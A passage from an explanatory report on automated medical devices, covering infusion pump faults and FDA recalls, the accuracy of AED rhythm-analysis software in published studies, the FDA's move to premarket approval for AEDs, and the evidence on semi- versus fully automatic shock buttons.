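Air detectors involve a similar tradeoff. A pump set to ignore larger bubbles interrupts fewer infusions but lets more air through. An FDA recall of Zyno Medical pumps concerned a software defect that could let a 1.0 millilitre bubble pass undetected.

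Linked backup pumps, like those in the French trial, come closest to removing the interruption. They need a second pump and syringe at the bedside and nurses trained to set them up. A blockage in the part of the line the pumps share stops them both. In a manual alternative, double pumping, a nurse runs the two syringes together, raising the rate of one as she lowers the rate of the other. This takes more of her time than a quick switch, and the overlap can briefly give too much or too little of the drug. *Modified Quick Change Method for Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange in Critically Ill Patients* notes that patients in shock are extremely sensitive to slight changes in the rate.

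A hospital can also leave the pump as it is and help the nurse arrive sooner. Waterson and Bedner cite a neonatal unit that introduced central monitoring of its pumps and changed its layout. Staff responded to alarms for short-acting drugs 31 percent faster, and the number of alarms fell by 56 percent. The study could not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Pumps that stopped when they should not have

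Pump faults are a long-standing problem. According to Hall and colleagues, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Several recent recalls concern pumps that stopped without good reason or delivered too little. The FDA put all the recalls in the table in its most serious category.

| Pump | FDA notice | Fault | Serious harm reported |
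|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths Medical CADD-Solis | June 2025 | False alarm for a blockage between bag and pump halts the infusion | None |
| Smiths Medical CADD-Solis | June 2025 | Lost wireless connection halts the infusion | None |
| Baxter Novum IQ | July 2025 | Too little drug, or none, after a large increase in rate | 79 injuries, 2 deaths |
| BD Alaris with certain tubing | September 2025, updated October 2026 | Inaccurate flow and late blockage alarms | None |
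| Fresenius Kabi Ivenix | February 2026 | Battery runs out without the usual warnings; screen freezes after certain entries | 2 injuries |
| Fresenius Kabi Ivenix | July 2026 | False battery reading shuts the pump down | None |

The false blockage alarm in FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* could occur when a patient went an hour or more between doses after a nurse had attached new tubing, unless the nurse had programmed a keep-open flow. The wireless fault is harder to excuse because turning the wireless function off does not affect the pump's clinical operation, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* on that fault. Yet a change to the hospital's network settings could break the pump's connection, and the pump then stopped the infusion until someone switched it off and on again, which could leave patients without a drug they needed.

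In one of the Ivenix faults, the pump could freeze when it rejected a rate above the drug library's limits that a nurse had typed with two leading zeros, such as 0010. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* warned that this might interrupt an infusion already running. Fresenius Kabi told hospitals to install software version 5.10.2, which fixed the freeze and the missing battery warnings, as soon as possible. That version introduced the next fault in the table, in which the software could misread the battery's health, sound an alarm and shut the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*.

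The worst reported harm came from a pump that appeared to be running. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* for the Novum IQ reports that the pump could deliver too little after a nurse more than doubled the rate, and the shortfall grew with the size of the increase and the time spent at the lower rate. At worst, the patient received nothing. A nurse who raised the rate because a patient's blood pressure was collapsing might see the new rate on the screen and conclude that the drug was not working. The same model could also deliver too little after a long standby, because the pump had squeezed the tubing out of shape (FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* on standby mode). Baxter told staff not to leave it in standby for more than two and a half hours at flows above 50 millilitres an hour, the FDA reported.

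These counts depend on how many pumps were in use and on what hospitals reported to the manufacturers, so they are not rates. The Baxter figure may also include harm from tubing that staff had loaded wrongly. Still, a shortfall without an alarm would plausibly do more damage than a stop with one, because the alarm brings someone to the bedside. *Soundless Trouble* describes two intensive care patients with persistent low blood pressure that doctors eventually traced to their syringe pumps. One was a 53-year-old woman whose pressure swung between 90/50 and 200/140 within seconds.

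Silent faults are also more likely to go unreported. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) relays the FDA's warning that users may not recognize the pump as the cause of a change in a patient's condition. BD had reported no serious injuries by August 2026, but an injury would go unreported if nobody suspected the pump.

### Defibrillators and the cost of doing nothing

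Withholding the shock from a patient in ventricular fibrillation is a lethal error. A defibrillator that does nothing when its rhythm analysis is uncertain is therefore not defaulting to the safe option, because it risks leaving a fatal rhythm untreated.

How sure it should be depends on the two harms in the error-cost formula, *M* for missing a needed shock and *W* for giving a wrong one. Suppose the device puts the probability of fibrillation at *p*. Withholding the shock has an expected harm of *pM*, and giving it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*. Shocking is better when

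*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong shock were a tenth as harmful as a missed one, the device should shock whenever fibrillation was more than about 9 percent likely. Designers have reason to require more certainty, because a badly timed shock can start fibrillation in someone who has only fainted. This makes *W*, the harm of a wrong shock, much larger for a patient whose heart is still pumping. But however large *W* is, the formula does not treat doing nothing as the default.

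Delaying a shock briefly is different from withholding it. The MADIT-RIT trial showed that an implanted defibrillator can often take longer to check the rhythm without more patients dying. An AED that wrongly advises against a shock may not analyse the rhythm again for two minutes. Stieglis and colleagues found that the patient's chance of survival falls by 6 percent a minute, so a two-minute delay reduces it by about 12 percent.

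### How long the patient can wait

Stopping treatment is safe if the patient can do without it for longer than it takes someone to arrive and restore it. The interruption begins when the treatment stops reaching the patient, which may be well before the alarm, so responding to the alarm within seven seconds does little good if the line has already been blocked for an hour. Waterson and Bedner therefore count the time without an infusion as the time to the alarm plus the time the clinician takes to react.

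Stopping treatment is safe only if someone can resume it before the patient is harmed. Stopping pain relief at home was safe even when the patient took most of an hour to clear the alarm. Pausing an opioid pump is usually safe too. An insulin pump can safely stay suspended for longer, but a prolonged suspension can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Stopping noradrenaline is safe only if the fault triggers an alarm promptly and a nurse is within a minute or two. A patient in fibrillation has only minutes, and the person who arrives must have a defibrillator that will deliver the shock.

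Whether stopping is safe depends on the staffing as much as on the drug or the device. A pump that can safely stop beside an intensive care nurse may be dangerous if it stops while the patient is being taken to a scan without one. In its advice about the false battery reading, Fresenius Kabi said that until it had corrected the software, a registered nurse should accompany any patient being moved on an affected pump while receiving a critical or short-acting drug.

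## What evidence let external defibrillators decide when to shock

The software in an automated external defibrillator (AED) determines whether a patient needs a shock. Engineers have tested that software on libraries of recorded heart rhythms, and doctors have checked its decisions after real cardiac arrests. Researchers have also studied the devices in use by ambulance technicians, and later by volunteers in shopping malls.

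### From the pads to the button

The pads on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical signal, which is usually about a thousandth of a volt. Philips (2017) describes three parts to its AED's analysis: checking the pads' contact with the skin, detecting interference, and identifying the rhythm. A loose pad or a moving patient can produce a trace that looks like fibrillation, or can hide real fibrillation.

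Filters remove slow drift from breathing and faster interference from mains electricity. The software then measures features of the remaining signal, such as its rate, height and regularity. In fibrillation, the height and spacing of the waves keep changing. If the heart has no electrical activity, the trace is almost flat.

The cut-offs doctors use to label recordings show how close fibrillation and a flat line can be. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing algorithm*, counted fibrillation as clearly shockable if the wave was more than 200 microvolts (millionths of a volt) high, and a trace as a flat line if it stayed below 100 microvolts for more than four seconds. Fibrillation between these levels is called "fine", and software often misses it. *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation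 detection algorithms for automated external defibrillators* instead stresses the distinction between fibrillation and a fast but stable normal rhythm. Someone who has collapsed without a cardiac arrest may have such a rhythm, as may a patient whose heartbeat was restored by an earlier shock.

A few seconds of signal can be misleading, so designers often have the software classify several short segments and require the same result from enough of them. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the Jewel, a wearable defibrillator, describes a strict version in which a set number of consecutive segments must look shockable before the alarm starts. The device then analyses the rhythm further and gives the wearer eight more seconds to hold off the shock. An AED has to be quicker because its patient has already collapsed. If it finds a shockable rhythm, it charges, and a semi-automatic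 model then enables the shock button.

### The 1997 performance goals

An AED that advised a shock for everyone would never miss fibrillation, but its specificity would be zero. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (2010), by the FDA scientists Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, uses this extreme case to show that designers can trade sensitivity for specificity by moving a cut-off. The paper explains the performance goals that the American Heart Association (AHA) published in 1997, which national and international standards also use. The AHA set a separate goal for each kind of rhythm and recommended that three experts agree on the label of every test recording.

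| Rhythm | Right advice | Minimum recordings | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation, except fine | Shock | 200 | Over 90% correct |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | 50 | Over 75% correct |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | Over 99% correct |
| Other organised rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | 30 | Over 95% correct |
| Flat line | No shock | 100 | Over 95% correct |
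| Fine ventricular fibrillation | Uncertain | 25 | Report only |
| Slower ventricular tachycardia | Uncertain | 25 | Report only |

The goal is highest for a normal rhythm because a heart in that rhythm is usually pumping blood, and a shock could stop it. The FDA warned in a proposed order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator System* (2013), that a shock to a normal rhythm may induce fibrillation. A flat line has no useful rhythm for a shock to disrupt. The goal for rapid ventricular tachycardia is probably lower because the rhythm is hard to tell from fast rhythms that start in the atria, and some patients with it still have a pulse.

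The sample sizes limit what a perfect score can prove. If an AED makes no errors on *n* recordings, the lower 90 percent confidence limit on its specificity is the value *p* for which *pⁿ* = 0.1. For 100 normal rhythms, *p* is about 97.7 percent. To demonstrate 99 percent specificity at the same confidence, a maker would need about 230 recordings without an error.

Manufacturers still report results in these categories, as in *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*, an appendix to a defibrillator manual. But the AHA's tests use recordings without interference, so an AED that meets every goal can still do worse on a patient in a moving ambulance.

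### Eight hundred cardiac arrests

Suppose rescuers attach AEDs to 800 people in cardiac arrest, 200 of whom have a shockable rhythm. The software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, close to the minimums in most of the 1997 goals.

| Patients | Shock advised | No shock advised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a shockable rhythm | 180 | 20 |
| 600 without one | 30 | 570 |

One in seven of the shocks the AED advises is wrong. Raising its specificity to 99 percent would cut the wrong shocks from 30 to 6, but if the designer did that by moving a cut-off, the AED would miss more than 20 of the patients who needed a shock.

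Whether 30 wrong shocks are acceptable depends on the alternative. If rescuers instead waited five minutes for an ambulance crew who read every rhythm perfectly, the delay would reduce the chance of survival by about 27 percent for each of the 180 patients the AED would have correctly shocked, at the 6 percent a minute that Stieglis and colleagues found. That combined loss is as bad as leaving about 48 of them without a shock. The 20 patients the AED misses would wait for the crew either way, so they don't affect the comparison. Waiting would therefore be better only if a wrong shock did more than 1.6 times as much harm as missing a needed one.

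A wrong shock to someone without a pulse almost certainly does much less harm than that, because their circulation has already stopped and they do not feel the shock. The main harm is the pause in chest compressions while everyone stands clear, though the shock may also injure some heart muscle. In *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators used by emergency medical services personnel* (2015), patients received 15 shocks for rhythms that did not call for one, and none of those rhythms deteriorated afterwards. With so few shocks, the true risk of deterioration could still be as high as 14 percent, by the same calculation as above.

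A mistaken shock is worse for someone with an ICD than for someone being treated with an AED, because the person with the ICD is usually awake and has a beating heart. An ICD also has far more chances to make a mistake. An AED that analyses the rhythm every two minutes during a 20-minute resuscitation makes about ten decisions. An ICD that made a decision every ten seconds would make 8,640 a day, and with a specificity of 99 percent it would wrongly call for a shock about 86 times a day. This is only a rough guide, because real errors come in clusters.

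Keeping the harm from a wrong shock low also depends on the rescuer checking the patient first, because someone who has fainted or taken an overdose may still have a pulse. The FDA's proposed order describes AEDs as intended for people who are both unresponsive and not breathing normally.

### How accurate AEDs are in real arrests

An early American study, *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), reviewed 3,448 rhythms that AEDs analysed in Boston between 1995 and 1997. Only two patients' rhythms led to an inappropriate shock, but 130 shockable rhythms were not shocked, for a sensitivity of 81 percent. That figure includes both device and operator errors. The reviewers attributed 55 of the 130 missed shocks to the device and 70 to the operator. If they had counted only the device's errors, sensitivity would have been a little over 90 percent.

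Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) found better results in the Netherlands in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. The AEDs recognised 99 percent of coarse fibrillation and correctly advised against a shock for 98 percent of non-shockable rhythms. They advised 1,091 shocks, 44 of them wrongly. The researchers attributed 28 of these errors to the operator and 15 to the device. Only two of the 44 led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm.

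*Inaccurate treatment decisions* reported a sensitivity of only 84 percent, partly because it included fine fibrillation, which accounted for 7 of the 23 missed rhythms. Interference accounted for another 7. Doctors judged that the missed or delayed shock mattered clinically in six cases. Four of those patients survived with some neurological damage.

Ambulance staff used many of these devices. For public AEDs used by bystanders, Derkenne, Jost and colleagues (2020) reported a sensitivity of 87.6 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent in *Insufficient quality of public automated external defibrillator recordings in the greater Paris area*. They could recover recordings for only 182 of 258 patients, and they needed 16 software programs to read them. They could not explain about half of the wrong decisions because data were missing. Investigators might struggle to find a recurring flaw in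 a manufacturer's algorithm from records like these.

Children's hearts beat faster than adults', so software built for adults could misread their rhythms. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of children's cardiac arrests, the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 non-shockable ones. It recognised 71 of 73 cases of ordinary fibrillation but only 2 of 6 rapid ventricular tachycardias.

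The table includes Didon and colleagues' results, which came from AEDs that also analyse the rhythm during chest compressions.

| Study | Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance and error analysis* | Boston, 1995–1997 | 81% (AED and operator) | 99.9% |
| *Inaccurate treatment decisions* | 135 ambulance patients | 84% | 96% |
| Zijlstra and colleagues | Netherlands, 2012–2014 | 99% (excluding fine fibrillation) | 98% |
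| Derkenne and colleagues | Public AEDs, Paris area, 2017–2019 | 88% | 99.5% |
| Didon and colleagues | Paris area, 2021–2022 | 95% (excluding fine fibrillation) | 99.4% |
| *Automated external defibrillator* | Children | 89% | 99.8% |

The differences in sensitivity reflect what each study counted as well as how good the devices were. Specificity was at least 96 percent in every study, so AEDs err mainly by withholding needed shocks. That fits the designers' priorities, but for a patient without a pulse, a missed shock is more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

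Ambulance staff also misread some rhythms. Betzer and Lyngby (2016), in *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest*, showed 20 rhythms to 14 Danish ambulance staff, who classified 93 percent of them correctly. An AED classified all 20 correctly and took about as long (6.7 seconds, against 6.4 for the staff). Because the study used so few rhythms, it is only weak evidence that the AED was better, but it gives no reason to think the staff were better.

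The most reassuring evidence that AEDs do not advise shocks for people who are not in cardiac arrest comes from an airline. DiMarco explains in *Outcomes with Automated External Defibrillators* that before AEDs, people needed many hours of training to recognise dangerous rhythms, which cabin crew did not have. Page and colleagues (2000) studied 200 passengers and others to whom staff had attached an AED. Only about half had documented loss of consciousness. The AED advised a shock for all 14 people with recorded fibrillation and for nobody else.

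### Reading the rhythm during chest compressions

Chest compressions add large waves to the ECG trace. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal Prior to AED Shock Advisory*, a 2026 paper, reports that a commercial AED's algorithm recognised every case of fibrillation in clean recordings but only 72 percent of cases in recordings with compression noise. Because of this interference, most AEDs tell rescuers to stop compressions during the analysis, which stops the blood flow that compressions provide.

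To limit these pauses, a conventional AED checks the rhythm only every two minutes. But fibrillation returns in more than half of the patients whose first shock stops it, usually within a minute, according to research that Didon and colleagues cite. These patients may then wait more than a minute for the next analysis.

The AEDs in the study use a two-step method. After the first analysis advises a shock, the rescuers resume compressions while the AED analyses the noisy signal in 16-second segments. If a result looks shockable once a minute has passed, the AED prompts the rescuers to pause and confirms the rhythm on five seconds of clean signal before it advises a shock. Otherwise compressions continue for the full two minutes.

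In the first step, which used the noisy signal, the software detected 93 percent of fibrillation but misclassified 13 percent of flat lines as a shockable rhythm. The second step correctly classified all of those flat lines as non-shockable. Across both steps, the AEDs wrongly advised a shock in 3 of 1,465 analyses of non-shockable rhythms. A mistake at the first step causes a pause of about ten seconds, so the designers could tolerate more errors there. The median time between the return of fibrillation and the next shock fell from 117 seconds with the earlier method to 53 seconds.

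The study included only 16 recordings of normal rhythm, well short of the AHA's minimum of 100. The AEDs classified all 16 correctly, but with so few recordings, their true specificity could be as low as about 87 percent. The researchers had, however, tested the algorithm on such rhythms before. Two authors worked for the manufacturer, and one of them holds the patents.

Didon and colleagues also compared their results with a 2021 study of a rival algorithm. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 98.0 percent against 97.8. Krauthamer and colleagues warn against relying on that measure because missed shocks and wrong shocks count equally towards it, and here the two algorithms made different errors. The rival missed 5 percent of fibrillation, compared with 9 percent for the Paris AEDs, but wrongly advised a shock for 2.5 percent of flat lines, compared with none. Because a shock does little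 harm to a patient with a flat line, the rival's balance may be better.

Machine learning may eventually remove the need for the pause. In *Role of artificial intelligence in defibrillators* (2022), Brown, Conway and colleagues reviewed algorithms that learn from recordings when to shock. In 2024, Didon and colleagues knew of no AED that used such an algorithm to analyse the rhythm during compressions. The 2026 paper instead describes a neural network trained to remove the compression noise before the existing algorithm analyses the signal. This raised sensitivity for fibrillation from 72 to 94 percent. But with the network alone, specificity for normal rhythms, for which a wrong shock is most dangerous, was 98.8 percent, just below the AHA's goal of 99.

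### From paramedics to volunteers

In the 1970s, American ambulance services generally left defibrillation to paramedics, because somebody had to read the heart rhythm. Emergency medical technicians had much less training and often arrived first. In King County, around Seattle, Eisenberg and colleagues (1980) taught technicians to recognise fibrillation on a screen and shock it. Of 38 patients in fibrillation, 10 survived, compared with 4 of 56 when technicians gave only CPR until paramedics came. Stults and colleagues (1984) found a similar difference in rural Iowa, where 12 of 64 patients survived with the trained technicians and 1 of 31 without them.

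These studies supported an earlier shock, but a person still made the decision. Cummins and colleagues (1987) came closer to testing the software with a controlled trial in which technicians used either an AED or a manual defibrillator. The first shock came about a minute sooner with the AED, and survival did not differ detectably between the two. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in survival, but its results suggested that letting the software decide saved time and did patients little harm.

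Once technicians no longer had to read the rhythm, there was less reason to limit defibrillation to ambulance crews. Weaver and colleagues (1988) studied Seattle firefighters, who usually reached patients before paramedics. When firefighters used an AED, 84 of 276 patients in fibrillation survived (30 percent), compared with 44 of 228 (19 percent) when they gave only CPR and left the shock to paramedics. The groups were not randomised, so other differences between them may have contributed.

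The largest test with people who had no duty to respond was a trial at 993 sites in the United States and Canada, such as shopping malls and apartment complexes. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues, 2004) reports the trial, which randomly assigned sites to train volunteers in CPR alone or in both CPR and AED use. More than 19,000 volunteers took part. Each site had to be able to get an AED to a patient within three minutes.

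| | CPR only | CPR and AED |
|---|---|---|
| Definite cardiac arrests | 107 | 128 |
| Average time from emergency call to first rhythm check | 8.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Patients shocked by an AED before the ambulance crew took over | 2 | 44 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 15 | 30 |

The investigators compared the number of survivors instead of the survival rate, because volunteers with an AED might be more likely to report an arrest or respond to one. The number doubled, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 7 percent increase to a nearly fourfold increase. Survivors in the two groups had similar brain function.

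Nobody in the trial received an inappropriate shock. Because only 44 people in the AED group were shocked, this rules out, at 90 percent confidence, only error rates above about 5 percent of those shocked, so it is consistent with the 4 percent of wrong shock advice that Zijlstra and colleagues later found. The trial tested whether volunteers with an AED save more people than volunteers without one, which is the right comparison for a shopping mall, where nobody could have read the heart rhythm themselves.

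The benefit came almost entirely from public places. Only two people survived in the residential buildings, one in each group, although most cardiac arrests happen at home. Bardy and colleagues (2008) later gave AEDs to the households of heart attack survivors. Among about 7,000 patients, the share who died was almost the same with an AED at home as without one. Many arrests had no witness who could have used the AED.

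### Why the FDA demanded stricter review

In 1985, the year the implanted defibrillator received premarket approval, the FDA let AEDs onto the market through 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's proposed order, the application combined two kinds of device already on sale, a low-energy defibrillator and a detector that sounds an alarm for abnormal rhythms. Connecting them was new, and it meant that the detector determined whether the patient could receive a shock. Equivalence to two separate devices provided little direct evidence that the combination was safe.

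The detector was then in class III, so the AED went into class III too. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, but US law lets makers of device types that date from before May 1976 keep using 510(k) clearance until the FDA orders otherwise. The FDA took 30 years to issue that order for AEDs. In the meantime, makers could get large changes cleared by comparing new models with their own earlier ones. In an application that Innolitics reproduces, the maker of the Powerheart AED sought clearance for a fully automatic version on the ground that it was equivalent to Powerheart models the FDA had already cleared.

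In 2009 the FDA asked manufacturers for information to help it decide how to classify automated external defibrillators (AEDs). The manufacturers argued for class II, and one filed a formal petition. An advisory panel met on 25 January 2011, and most of its members recommended class III because AEDs are lifesaving devices and had a poor record under 510(k) clearance. The number of adverse event reports per year had more than doubled between 2005 and 2010. ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) gives totals of about 72,000 such reports and more than 100 recalls between January 2005 and September 2014.

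The FDA proposed requiring premarket approval for AEDs in 2013 and issued the final order in January 2015. According to the order in the Federal Register, makers had carried out more than 40 further recalls in the agency's two more serious categories since the panel met, affecting over 2 million AEDs. The most common causes were weak control over design, purchasing and the checking of parts on arrival. The problem was therefore mostly that devices might not work at all. A patient who needs a shock goes without one whether the AED fails or its software misses the rhythm. If the software recognises 95 percent of shockable rhythms but 5 percent of AEDs do not work, the effective sensitivity is about 90 percent.

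The FDA received 66 comments, many of which opposed requiring premarket approval. Several argued that research had already shown AEDs to be safe and effective, and that the requirement would raise prices, slow innovation and leave fewer AEDs in public places. The FDA agreed that many AEDs had proved effective in clinical use, but replied that most makers already had the clinical data they needed and that better manufacturing would save them the cost of recalls.

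Others blamed users for letting batteries and pads expire or skipping regular checks. The FDA accepted that maintenance and training matter, but said it was concerned with faults in design and manufacture. Critics also pointed out that the agency had not shown how many AEDs were in use, so nobody could calculate a failure rate. One analysis found no significant rise in the rate of reports from 2007 to 2011. Many reports came from AEDs that had failed routine self-tests, which critics saw as a safety feature working as intended.

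The critics' objection to the rates was reasonable, and the FDA conceded that it usually lacked complete figures for devices in use. Its answer on self-tests was stronger, because some failed self-tests reveal faults that could leave an AED unusable in an emergency. The recalls were also better evidence than the reports, because the makers themselves had decided those devices needed correcting.

Some makers proposed keeping 510(k) clearance and adding special controls, such as performance standards and closer monitoring after sale. The FDA replied that it generally does not inspect factories before granting 510(k) clearance, and usually may not refuse clearance over a factory's violations of manufacturing rules. Makers also had not been required to report many of the changes that later led to recalls. Premarket approval closed both gaps. An official confirmed in an FDA (2015) webinar for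 manufacturers that each application would lead to an inspection.

FDA did not want the new rule to take working AEDs out of use. Makers had until August 2016 to apply for premarket approval of the models they were selling, and could keep selling them during the review. Companies that made only pads, batteries and other essential accessories had five years. The Powerheart AEDs, on sale since 2003, received premarket approval in December 2018 without another advisory panel, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018).

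In the order, the FDA did not reconsider whether software should decide when to shock. One commenter objected to the FDA's statement that AEDs "diagnose" dangerous rhythms, arguing that they only sense them. The FDA disagreed because an AED interprets the heart's signal to assess whether the patient should receive a shock. But the regulation itself describes an AED as a device that "analyzes" and "interprets" the rhythm, and does not use the word "diagnose".

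## What the person at the shock button adds

Someone using a semi-automatic AED may not be able to read a heart rhythm but can see whether anyone is touching the patient, which the software cannot do reliably. *Semi vs fully automatic Defibrillator*, a buying guide from the British first-aid charity St John Ambulance, describes the button as a chance to make this final check. St John in New Zealand adds that a user who presses the button quickly can restart chest compressions sooner.

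The button is therefore worth having if people make that check and the injuries they prevent outweigh the harm from shocks they give late or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers and manikins.

### Keeping people clear of the patient

*Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues, 2008) tested the check directly. The researchers randomly assigned 176 untrained people to use a fully automatic or a semi-automatic version of the same AED in a simulated cardiac arrest, where a bystander was touching the manikin's upper arm. In the 150 attempts they could analyse, they judged from video whether the rescuer or the bystander was touching the manikin when the AED gave the shock.

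| | Fully automatic (68 users) | Semi-automatic (82 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander clear | 37% | 23% |
| Rescuer and bystander both clear | 34% | 18% |

In 63 of the 82 attempts with a button, the bystander was still touching the manikin when the shock was delivered, so most users did not do the button's main task of making sure everyone was clear. The rescuers themselves were clear in 65 percent of all attempts, with no difference between the button and fully automatic versions. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the fully automatic AED's extra instructions may have helped, and that people using the button may have paid less attention to the bystander.

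The researchers lost 26 attempts to technical problems and breaches of the protocol, which weakens the comparison. If they divided the 176 people evenly, about 20 of the lost attempts were in the fully automatic group and only 6 in the other. Counting every lost attempt as unsafe would make 26 percent of attempts unsafe in the fully automatic group and 17 percent in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore supports the claim that a button fails to protect bystanders more strongly than the claim that removing it protects them.

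People who use an AED alone seem to stay clear of the patient more often. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (2005), Beckers, Fries and colleagues tested 236 first-year medical students one at a time. On their first attempt, 92 percent gave a shock safely using an AED with a shock button, and 96 percent did so using one without. In *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004), none of 64 volunteers had significant contact with the manikin during the shock. The rescuers in the Hosmans study did worse, perhaps because the bystander distracted them.

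The risk is therefore mostly to other people at the scene, whom users often forget. In a randomised simulation, *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 85 of 90 users did not clear other people away before the shock.

### How often rescuers get hurt

Contact during a shock does not often cause serious injury, because the current flows mainly between the two pads, through the patient's chest. Someone holding the patient's arm is usually exposed to only a small part of it. If serious injuries were common, these results would be alarming for both kinds of AED.

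*European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025) describes an international review that found very few reports of harm to people giving CPR or using a defibrillator. The review covered five experimental studies and one case report published since 2008. In the experiments, researchers measured how much current leaked to people nearby during planned shocks for patients with abnormal rhythms. The guideline rates the risk of harm from an accidental shock during AED use as "low".

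Minor jolts probably go unreported, and a review of so few studies cannot rule out a rare serious injury. Still, people may well touch patients during real shocks about as often as they do in simulations. If they do, they are using the button poorly, but the shortage of injury reports suggests that most contact does little damage and that the risk the button guards against is small.

### How much time the button costs

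A fully automatic AED doesn't wait for a person to press the shock button, but it must wait a fixed time so that people can hear the warning and move away. The students in the Beckers study used a training version of one AED, which delivers no current and can run in fully automatic or semi-automatic mode.

| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm analysis ends | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
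| Earliest possible shock | 18 seconds, if the user presses at once | 21 seconds |
| Average time from start of test to shock, no instruction | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Average time a week later, after a 15-minute lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |

The times in the first two rows are measured from the start of the analysis. The button users were faster in both tests, but the built-in timing accounts for at most 3 seconds of the 7.7-second gap in the first test, even if every student pressed instantly. The rest of the gap probably arose before the analysis began, while the students were opening the AED and placing the pads. Nobody had reached the button yet, which suggests that the voice prompts or chance differences between the groups were responsible. Beckers and colleagues also thought that different prompts might have changed the result.

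Stieglis and colleagues found that the chance of survival falls by 6 percent a minute, so a 7.7-second delay would reduce it by less than 1 percent. A few very slow users matter more. *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, by the AED maker Avive, gives the delay between attaching the pads and the first shock for groups of 68 and 82 people, the same sizes as in the Hosmans study. The average was 22 seconds with the fully automatic AED and 24 with the button, but the delays ranged from 18 to 29 seconds with the fully automatic AED and from 11 to 99 with the button. A patient who waited 99 seconds instead of 22 would have about an 8 percent lower chance of survival.

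An earlier trial supports this. *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation* (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, 2005) tested untrained nursing students. According to Avive, students using the fully automatic version followed the protocol more closely, and the time they took to give three shocks varied less. Their error rate was 0 percent, compared with 7 percent for the semi-automatic version. Avive has a commercial interest in AEDs, but one would expect times to vary less with a machine that always waits the same number of seconds.

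Rescuers usually stop chest compressions while they wait to give the shock, which makes the wait more harmful. *Part 7* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on basic life support for adults, recommends keeping this pause as short as possible.

### Shocks that nobody gave

Zijlstra and colleagues found that AEDs in their Dutch recordings advised a shock 1,091 times, and that no shock followed in 59 of those cases. In 33 the operator failed to deliver it, in 17 someone removed the AED, in 8 the operator pressed the "off" button, and one had another cause. A fully automatic AED would probably have given the 33 shocks, but it could not have helped a patient after someone had removed it or switched it off.

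The same data roughly show whether people held back the right shocks. Patients had a shockable rhythm in 1,073 of the analyses, and in 67 of these they received no shock from the AED. The AED had wrongly advised against a shock in 26 of the 67. In the other 41, it correctly advised a shock but nobody delivered it. The remaining 18 of the 59 undelivered shocks must therefore have been ones that the AED was wrong to advise.

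| AED's advice to shock | Shock given | No shock given |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1,047) | 1,006 | 41 |
| Wrong (44) | 26 | 18 |

Operators did not deliver about 41 percent of the shocks that the device wrongly advised, compared with 4 percent of those it correctly advised. That is much better than one would expect from people who cannot read a heart rhythm. They may have noticed other signs, such as the patient moving or starting to breathe. Operators also caused many of the wrong recommendations, for instance by disturbing the patient during the analysis, and some may have realised this.

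The button may have contributed little, because removing the AED or switching it off could explain why all 18 wrong shocks were not delivered. The most favorable assumption for the button is that all 18 were among the 33 shocks that operators failed to deliver. It would then have prevented 18 wrong shocks and 15 correct ones. Patients would still do better without it unless a wrong shock did more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a missed one. In a patient without a pulse, a wrong shock probably does far less harm than that. A missed shock also does less harm if the AED advises another one two minutes later, though the delay still lowers the chance of survival.

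Removing the button can also cause missed shocks. In the second Beckers test, all 118 students with a semi-automatic AED gave a shock, but three of the 118 with a fully automatic one did not. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the AED off while looking for a shock button. Such a small difference could be due to chance, but people who have seen a defibrillator with a button may expect every defibrillator to have one.

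Many patients lose their chance of a shock before the point where someone would press the shock button, and a fully automatic AED can't help them if nobody fetches it or turns it on. In *Effects of AED device features on performance by untrained laypersons*, 11 of 120 people gave no shock, and eight of the 11 never turned the AED on. In an American registry that the American Heart Association cites, bystanders used an AED in only 7.9 percent of cardiac arrests outside hospital in 2024.

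### Ambulance crews

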